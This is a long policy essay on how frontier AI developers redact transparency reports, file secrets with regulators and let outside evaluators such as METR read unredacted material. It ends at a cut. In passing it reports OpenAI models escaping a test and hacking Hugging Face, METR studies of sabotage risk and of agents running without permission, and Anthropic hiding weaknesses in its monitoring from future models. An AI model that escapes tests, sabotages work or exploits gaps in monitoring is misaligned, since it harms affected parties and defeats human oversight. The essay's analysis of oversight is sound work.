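The failure of EPA's older system is a useful warning for drafters of AI rules. Companies could claim confidentiality with little effort, the agency had to do a lot of work to challenge them, and almost every company made claims. The three state AI laws also leave it to officials to find bad redactions. But EPA had to oversee tens of thousands of chemicals, while only a handful of companies are large frontier developers. If eight developers each published ten documents a year with five redactions in each, an agency would have 400 passages to read, which a small team could manage. If that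 were too many, the agency could read every material redaction and a random quarter of the rest.

Advance approval delays disclosure, which matters more for AI than for contracts. An agency that takes two months to approve redactions delays a warning by two months. It is better to let the developer publish on time and have someone check the redactions soon afterwards.

### What the published version must say

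The public has learned most about AI redactions from Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and marks at least some of its cuts. SB 53's redaction clause may not apply to all of these reports, because it covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the report might meet some legal requirements but that the company would address others in separate documents. A drafter who wants consistent redaction notices should also cover any voluntary document the developer cites as evidence of compliance.

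In that February report, Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title. The only explanation is a footnote: "This redaction is for public safety considerations." Readers learn the reason for the redaction but not the appendix's subject, its length or whether it affects the report's conclusions. If SB 53 applies, the footnote is probably insufficient, because the law requires a developer to describe the character of a redaction as well as the justification. Anthropic's best defence would be that even naming the subject was dangerous.

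Another footnote in the same report has nearly identical wording but is more useful because Anthropic attached it to a description of its rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights. A reader can therefore tell roughly what is missing and why a thief might want it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR read a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic removed before publication.

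In August, Anthropic removed the whole account of one incident from a report that it had asked its model Claude to review. In the review, which Anthropic published, Claude ranked the incident among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, according to The Next Web. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of Anthropic, as it acknowledged, but the company called the criticism fair. An abstracted account could have described the kind of rule the model broke, how staff noticed and what they changed, without the technical details.

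Anthropic made another August redaction for an unusual reason, which was to keep descriptions of certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of search indexes and training data, presumably so that future models would not learn about them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, reports the redaction and the company's reason for it, and calls the decision reasonable but "a notable extra gap in transparency". The law has no redaction ground written for this concern, though its public safety and cybersecurity grounds are both broad enough to cover it. If the only concern is what models might learn, a developer could show the passage to people who ask for it and still keep it off the open web.

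Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring, but only if Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Good redaction notices cannot prove that it wasn't, since a dishonest company could leave out the notices too, but an honest company can use them to show how much it has removed and from where.

Developers should also state in the notice whether the redaction is material and, if it is, whether the missing text would raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. A developer can write "The removed results would make the risk look higher" without revealing its methods, and readers will then know not to assume that the gap is harmless. The three state laws do not explicitly require either statement. A company might hesitate to admit in writing that it has removed something unfavorable, so a rule should require both statements explicitly rather than let the developer decide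 whether a description of the redaction's "character" includes them.

### Keeping the original and letting someone see it

The five-year retention period in the three laws is probably long enough for most documents, but none of the clauses says when it starts. If it starts at publication, a developer could destroy the unredacted version of a transparency report while people are still using the model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which was vetoed, would have avoided this problem by making developers keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The first version of New York's law did the same. Illinois uses a similar period, but only for audit reports.

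Keeping an unredacted original is of little use if nobody can ask for it. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General access to the full protocol. The first version of New York's RAISE Act gave access on request to the state's Attorney General and its homeland security division, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain no such right. An attorney general who suspects an unjustified redaction would have to use general investigative powers or sue, and would need a reason to suspect it without having seen the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so it must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

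New York could partly restore the right without new legislation. The New York State Senate's final text lets the new office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The text does not specify whether the office could insist on unredacted copies, so a regulation requiring them might face a challenge.

The Illinois General Assembly required each large developer, from 2028, to let its yearly auditor read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. State officials have a right only to the redacted audit report, though the law also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests.

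An auditor who checks only for compliance may decide that a redaction was lawful without asking whether it misled readers. METR addresses that problem more directly by judging redactions against its own four criteria. Anthropic has said it will ask everyone who reviews the full reports, inside and outside the company, whether its redactions are appropriate. It also lets its technical employees generally read the removed text, so it is hard to argue that one official with a legal duty of confidence could not safely read it.

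A drafter can solve most of these problems in two sentences: "The developer shall keep the unredacted document until five years after it withdraws the model. The developer shall show the document to the regulator within ten days of a written request."

### What an unjustified redaction costs

SB 53 does not list excessive redaction as a separate violation. The Attorney General would probably argue that a document with unnecessary redactions is not the "compliant document" the law requires, which would expose a large developer to a fine. If a notice gave a false reason for a redaction, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply too. Smaller frontier developers have to follow the redaction clause, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for them if they don't.

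The expected fine for improper redaction is small. If a developer has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the $1 million maximum for a first offence costs it $50,000 on average. Publishing a damaging result could cost it far more in lost sales, and publishing a real secret by mistake can't be undone. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend redaction in almost every doubtful case. The law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns developers against redacting so much that their disclosures are no longer useful, but that advice rests more on the risk to their reputation than on the fine.

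A larger fine would help, but the public mainly needs the missing text. None of the three laws expressly lets an official or a court order a developer to publish a passage that it had no right to remove. A drafter could add that power, with a daily penalty until the developer complies. New York and Illinois already impose a $1,000 daily penalty on large developers that do not file their statement of ownership and contacts. A rule should also exempt a developer from any fine if it redacted in good faith and publishes the passage promptly when ordered to. Otherwise, the developer has reason to fight every order.

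### Two specimen notices

Suppose that the imaginary developer from the previous section has removed the project-by-project evidence for its estimate of research speed-up. This notice is inadequate:

> Portions of this report have been redacted to protect confidential, proprietary or security-sensitive information.

A reader can't tell how many passages are missing, where they were or which reason applies to which passage. "Confidential" and "proprietary" are not grounds for redaction under SB 53.

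This one is adequate:

> We removed one table from Section 6.3, which shows how much AI sped up each of five research projects. We consider the table a trade secret because it would show other developers which kinds of research are easiest to automate. We have not published this information elsewhere, and we limit access to it within the company. The section still includes our overall estimate of 1.8 times, the range of 1.4 to 2.3, the definition of speed-up and the method of measurement. The redaction is material to the conclusion. Readers would need the table to check our range, and it would make the current speed-up look somewhat higher because the two most recent projects are above our overall estimate. An outside evaluator has seen the full table and may publish an opinion on whether it supports the range. We will next review the redaction on June 1, 2027, and we will keep the full version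 until five years after we withdraw the model.

The adequate notice takes about 150 words, and a rival learns from it only that recent projects went faster than average. Sometimes even naming the subject would help an attacker, but the developer can still give the length of the passage, the ground for redacting it, whether the redaction is material, and who has read the original.

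## Filing information in confidence with a regulator

When a developer redacts a passage from a public document, nobody outside the company may have read it. With confidential filing, the developer gives that passage, or a fuller summary than the public gets, to a government body that is either prohibited by law from releasing it or not required to. Officials can then check the developer's claims without revealing anything to competitors or attackers, provided they keep the file secure and have time to read it.

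A filing goes through four stages, and a drafter should settle a question about each:

1. Submission: what must the developer send, and how does it mark the parts it considers secret?
2. Storage: who may open the file, and when does the agency delete it?
3. Sharing: which other bodies may have a copy, and do the same limits bind them?
4. Release: what happens when a journalist or a competitor asks for it?

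Release needs the most care, because a general public-records law will decide it unless the disclosure rule says otherwise.

### When someone asks to see the file

Under the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, almost anyone, including a foreign competitor, can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency got from someone else.

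From 1974, courts mostly read "confidential" to cover only information whose release would cause harm. An agency could usually withhold information a company had been required to file only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future.

The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps between 2005 and 2010. The department refused. A trial judge found that releasing the figures might do the stores some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, because the ordinary meaning of "confidential" does not require harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily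 and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. The Court did not decide whether information still qualifies without such a promise. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices in the minority, would still have required genuine harm.

Under the *Argus Leader* test, whether information is confidential depends on how the company treats it, regardless of what release would do. A failed safety test that would only embarrass a developer is not a trade secret, but it could well be confidential commercial information if the developer has told nobody. Congress had already limited this protection in 2016 by allowing agencies to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means the company's commercial or financial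 interests. Agencies must therefore still foresee some harm to those interests, though courts have not settled how much.

Exemption 4 lets an agency refuse a request but does not forbid release. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. A company that learns of a planned release can also sue to stop it. A developer filing with a federal agency should mark what it considers secret, ask for a written promise of confidentiality, and avoid giving the same facts to reporters.

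A drafter can avoid most of this uncertainty by exempting a whole category of filings in the disclosure rule itself, as California did.

| Records law | When the agency may withhold a developer's filing | Can a strong public interest override that? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Exemption 4 | The company keeps the information private, and release would foreseeably harm its commercial interests | No |
| California, for SB 53 filings | Always | No |
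| New York, general rule for company filings | The filing is a trade secret, or release would cause substantial competitive injury | No |
| EU, general rule for commercial information | Release would undermine the company's commercial interests | Yes |

A categorical exemption also covers information that does not deserve protection. If a filing under SB 53 contains one secret and nine harmless facts, California can withhold all ten.

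### Incident reports and internal-use summaries in California

Developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

California law protects internal-use summaries and incident reports differently. The office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know" and guard them against unauthorised access, but the law does not require the same for incident reports. The office or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not list internal-use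 summaries among the documents they may share this way.

"Strongly consider" is a weak limit, since an official can consider a risk and send the report anyway. The exemption may also not cover the report once the Legislature or a federal agency has it, because it refers only to the California Public Records Act. The Legislature has its own open-records statute, and federal agencies are subject to the federal one. A drafter could fix this by requiring every recipient to protect the report as the office does.

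The office's larger problem so far has been that it is entitled to too little information. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have kept to the original bill.

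OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A lower threshold would bring in more reports of events that did no great harm, and companies will file those more candidly if they trust the office to keep them private.

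Two clauses in SB 53 could reduce the information California receives from developers. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that chooses to follow that rule need not report to the state. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing agreement contained a nondisclosure term, a developer might argue that it did not have to give the state the test results.

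### New York's filings

New York's filings will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already keeps its examiners' reports on banks confidential.

Under New York's Freedom of Information Law, any company that files information with a state agency can request confidentiality in writing when it files, with reasons, and the agency must then warn it before releasing anything. Information that isn't a trade secret is exempt if its release would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position, a test much like the federal one that the Supreme Court abandoned. Other exemptions cover records whose release could endanger someone's safety or weaken computer security.

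The 72-hour deadline for incident reports makes it harder to mark secrets, because the developer has to do it while still investigating the incident. A sensible developer would put the date, the harm and the response in the main report, and the technical details in a separate appendix for which it claims protection.

### Full reports to the EU AI Office

The AI Office receives much more information than any American state. A developer that signs the Code of Practice agrees to send the office its safety framework and a full report on each systemic-risk model, normally by the day it puts the model on the market. The developer may redact these documents only where national-security law requires it. That exception could grow, since the US government now classifies some of its standards for testing frontier models.

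Signatories also report a wider range of incidents. They have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt. They must send updates until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

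Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

Members of the public can still request documents under the EU's general access regulation of 2001, but the Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. In a similar case, PTC Therapeutics wanted the European Medicines Agency to withhold an entire clinical study report. The Court of Justice upheld the agency's decision to release most of it in 2020, because the company had not shown specifically how release would harm it. An AI developer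 that marks every page of a model report "confidential" could lose for the same reason. It would do better to identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing each one would cause harm.

### Federal filings: a lapsed duty and three bills

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defense. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

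The Act's confidentiality clause is still a useful model. Officials may not publish information that a company files in confidence unless the President decides that withholding it would be against the interests of national defense, and an official who deliberately breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they would give the government different information.

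| Proposal | How the regulator would learn about a model | Main danger for the developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator asks for more than it needs, since no standard defines what is relevant |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | A large file on an unreleased model sits in a government system |
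| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside the company | Evaluators see much more than any document would contain, and remember it |

The right-hand column is inferred from each design. An approval system is in principle the most demanding, because the regulator needs evidence to justify approval as well as refusal. Evaluators working inside the company could leave most documents there, so a hack of the agency would do less damage, but this arrangement relies more on the evaluators' discretion.

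Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would protect filings under all three proposals because Commerce is a federal agency. A sponsor who wants firmer protection could copy the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could end up filing similar secrets with Commerce, three states and the EU, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

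None of the three was law as of December 4, 2026. Any that a member has formally introduced will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsor will have to introduce it again.

### A federal testing framework the public cannot read

The Trump administration has set up its own voluntary system. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government can spend up to a month vetting the security risks of the most advanced models before their release, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The White House finished a separate framework containing the details by its August 1 deadline but has not published it.

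Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that White House staff went through the final version with selected companies on August 4, in meetings that included Nvidia employees. The administration says it is dealing with many more companies than the first three.

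*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports some of the framework's terms, which sources leaked. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. These safeguards are sensible ways to protect a developer's secrets, and publishing them would not have made them less effective.

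#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release models, and which customers get them early, without oversight from Congress or the public. The administration would answer that the framework is voluntary, though a company that depends on federal goodwill may not feel free to decline.

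The government soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely redacted, apart from the names of two White House officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" who get models before release, and the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

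On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement in September that The Information describes in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

| Records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
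| Draft executive order discussing legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The commercial ground for withholding the messages is plausible, because the government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. The government did not cite that ground for withholding the framework itself, so trade secrets are not why the public cannot read the rules.

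The deliberation argument looks weak for the framework. That exemption covers memos within and between agencies, and the White House has shown the framework to companies. Courts have also long required agencies to release the final policies they apply. Part of the government's claim rests on the President's right to confidential communications. Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, held in an *Opinion & Order* (2026) on an unrelated military memo that officials can lose this protection by circulating a document too widely. He also held that a judge may examine in private how far the document has spread. His ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply more strongly to a document that outsiders have seen.

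The national-security ground will be harder to overcome, since judges usually defer to the government on what is dangerous to reveal. But the exemption covers only information the government has properly classified. The June order classified the tests of cyber abilities and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Asked about it in August, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

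#### Whether secret rules favour large companies

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the President a letter asking him to publish the framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the discussions, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same point.

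The argument is strongest for a small company with a closed model close to the frontier. Such a company can't tell whether the government will want to review its next model or what security it must have ready. It also had no chance to object to terms that its largest competitors helped to shape. The argument is weaker for developers of open models, who avoid a month's wait because the framework leaves them out. No one has yet shown that a particular company lost business because it hadn't read the document.

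The groups accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework. They want the rules published, which is compatible with keeping each company's filings secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework to bank regulation, where outsiders know the standards banks must meet. The White House could publish the procedure, the security terms and the legal basis while withholding the capability threshold and the partners' names.

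Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were still pressing for the framework's text in October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that also has to satisfy the EU AI Office needs to know whether it does.

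### How confidential filing fails

If a regulator collects several developers' secrets, a thief can steal them from one place instead of many. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that listed companies use to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission and read earnings announcements before publication. The commission later said that traders had made at least $4.1 million by using those announcements. In January 2024 hackers got into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans, which are the same kind of document as a report on how a developer protects its weights. The government found no sign that the hackers had copied any of the plans.

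The best protection is for the regulator to hold less information. California asks developers only for summaries, and the EU requires regulators to delete information. A regulator could also read the most sensitive documents at the developer's office and take away only its notes and a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The developer would keep the documents, and the regulator could later prove whether they had been changed.

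Some filings will stay confidential because nobody at the regulator reads them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not their internal-use summaries. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect depends heavily on the resources of the agencies enforcing it. The volume should be manageable, since eight large developers filing every three months would send 32 summaries a year. It is harder to find people who can tell when a summary is evasive. Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident information is sorted is one of the choices that will shape California's system for years. One of the co-authors, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

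A legislature can require the agency to read every filing within a set time, and let it demand follow-up answers and charge large developers for the cost, as the US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies. Developers could also start each summary with a list of what has changed since the last one, so a small staff can see where to look.

Sharing a report too widely can undo the protection even if the regulator is careful. Each new recipient adds staff who may leak, systems that may be insecure and possibly a different records law. Staff also take what they know to new jobs. Among those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study, one now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and a regulator will recruit from the same small pool. A rule should therefore bind officials to secrecy after they leave, require a log of who has received each report, and give the developer notice before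 a copy goes to another agency, except in an emergency. Officials can often send a warning, such as "check your systems for this flaw", without sharing the report.

The last failure occurs when a regulator is the only outsider that knows about a danger and does nothing. Citizens can't complain about a warning they never heard of, and other developers with the same weakness don't know to fix it. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to government bodies but has no provision for passing them to other AI companies.

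As a remedy, California requires the office to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report from January 1, 2027. The report must give anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' complaints. As CalMatters points out, the public will not learn which models were involved.

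It is difficult to keep developers anonymous when there are so few of them. Statistical agencies often refuse to publish a figure that covers fewer than three firms, because readers could work out whose it is. California may have only one or two incidents to report in a year. The office might therefore publish too little to be useful. It would do better to describe the kind of failure, its cause and the repair, and leave out the date and the type of product. The law could also require the office to name the developer by a set date, such as two years after the repair, unless the developer shows that this would still do harm.

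The law also does not require the annual report to mention the internal-use summaries. The office could state how many summaries it received, whether the risks described in them rose or fell, and how many developers filed late, without revealing anything about a particular model.

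## Letting outside evaluators read what the public cannot

A confidential filing helps only if someone at the agency has the time and skill to read it. Developers can also open their records to an outside evaluator who publishes an opinion on them. The evaluator reads the unredacted documents, asks for more where the evidence seems weak, interviews staff and drafts a report. The developer then marks the facts it wants removed. In the published version, the evaluator gives its conclusions, describes what was removed and says whether the removed material affected those conclusions.

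Readers gain most from that last statement. When a developer writes its own redaction notice, readers have only its word that the redaction is harmless. An evaluator who has read the passage can confirm or deny that without disclosing any of the text. Readers must still trust the evaluator, who, unlike the developer, doesn't sell the model.

Most of the public experience with this arrangement comes from METR. Every review of a company's risk report listed in METR's *Updates* concerns Anthropic, which invited the scrutiny, so these reviews provide little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

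### Four tests for a redaction

In October 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic planned to make to its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) lists the four criteria that METR used.

| Criterion | What the evaluator asks | METR's answer in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much did the company remove, and of what kind? | Relatively little: technical details of data filtering and training, differences between model generations, and the status of internal research |
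| Justification | Do the company's public reasons fit the text it removed? | Yes. The text concerned misuse or commercial secrets, and competitors could plausibly have used it |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between secrecy and the public's interest reasonable? | Yes. Publishing the text would have added little to transparency or safety, or made things worse |
| Materiality | Does the evaluator's view of the report's claims depend on removed text? | Only for two items, both about how far the models differed from earlier ones |

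A redaction can pass some of these tests and fail others. A company might have a good reason to cut a number that its whole argument rests on. Something close to this happened in 2025, when Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic relied partly on an estimate of "effective compute", the computing power a developer would have needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The figure could help a rival work out how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, so METR agreed that the company should withhold it. But METR also recommended a summary, and in the final version Anthropic said it had shared such an estimate with METR.

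Because METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, it could also attest that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which no reader of the public version could have verified. This check is the best available answer to the worry that a company has quietly left out the worst parts, though it covers only text that was in the document to begin with.

Private criticism also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the complaints by then.

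The evaluator's own report can have gaps too. METR asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to rest on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 earlier that year. Sato, who worked on that evaluation, wrote that the cuts covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions.

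METR acknowledged at the time of the Anthropic review that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game them. An evaluator who depends on the company for answers can spot a weak argument far more easily than a false statement.

### METR's reviews in early 2026

For METR's March 2026 review, Anthropic supplied the unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, recommending that readers use the first review. Keeping the first review public is good practice, because otherwise a company that fixes its report after criticism leaves no record of the weakness. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

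METR's next review, in May, showed a limit of the four criteria. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, which contained the miscounted staff survey. Anthropic had based its argument largely on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, but the report only summarized them. In its updated review, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and said it had not examined whether the company was right to leave out the underlying evidence. The criteria apply to passages that a company removes, so they do not cover evidence that it only summarizes, and the state laws leave the same loophole.

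Every evaluator should also say whether the public version alone would have persuaded it, since everyone else has to judge by that version. METR did this in May 2026, when it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report, and that it accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence.

#### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose.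 They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR called this an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval.

At the top of its report, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. This assurance was looser than it sounds, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

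Under the most worrying term, a company could leave the project for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. If five companies joined such a project and the one with an alarming result dropped out, an accurate report on the other four would give readers too favorable a view of the industry. METR's report names four participants, and readers cannot find out whether a fifth withdrew.

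METR disclosed all this itself, and it may have had to let companies leave to get four competitors to take part. An evaluator could still remove most of the problem by announcing the participants before it starts work, because everyone would then know if a company left.

### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. No outside evaluator is known to have had such extensive access to a developer's research data before. The assessment shows both what such access can achieve and where it fails.

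Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

Anthropic showed METR data that would have interested any competitor. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

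Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

| What METR measured or judged | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
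| Overall judgment, using public and hidden evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise) |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The public can examine the evidence from the index, which suggests that Anthropic's progress could be anywhere from 1.1 times its former rate, almost no change, to 2.9 times, or nearly three years of former progress in one. METR's overall judgment also drew on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

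#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

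METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table was awkward to compile because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. But METR said that it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text. Mowshowitz singles out one painful loss, the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers learn that METR saw no sign of such a limit, but they cannot follow its reasoning.

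A reader who puts these redactions through METR's four tests gets a very different result from that of October 2025:

- The scope was large.
- The justification is believable. A rival that saw which training measurements had improved, and by how much, would know where to direct its own effort.
- Balance is the hard one. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."
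- The redactions were plainly material.

Both cases involved Anthropic as the developer and METR as the evaluator, and they differed mainly in subject. A developer can explain why a model is unlikely to commit sabotage without revealing much about how it trains models, but the evidence on research speed consists largely of training results. Anthropic probably had to withhold much of this evidence. Only METR and Anthropic can judge whether that included most of the best evidence.

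METR said that much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. An evaluator's verdict is a good substitute for evidence that any competent person would read the same way, but a much poorer one here, because another team might have looked at the same files and settled on 1.4. Anthropic could test that by letting a second evaluator read the record and publish its own number. This would expose no additional secrets as long as the second team also kept them confidential.

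Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators would then see the evidence, but a congressional committee can publish what it obtains, so a subpoena would be much riskier for Anthropic than a second evaluator.

In its summary of the story, AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out METR's range and its caveat about well-specified tasks. An evaluator who can't show the evidence should put the range in the same sentence as the estimate, so that it is harder for a hurried reader to skip.

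### Who has the last word on the text

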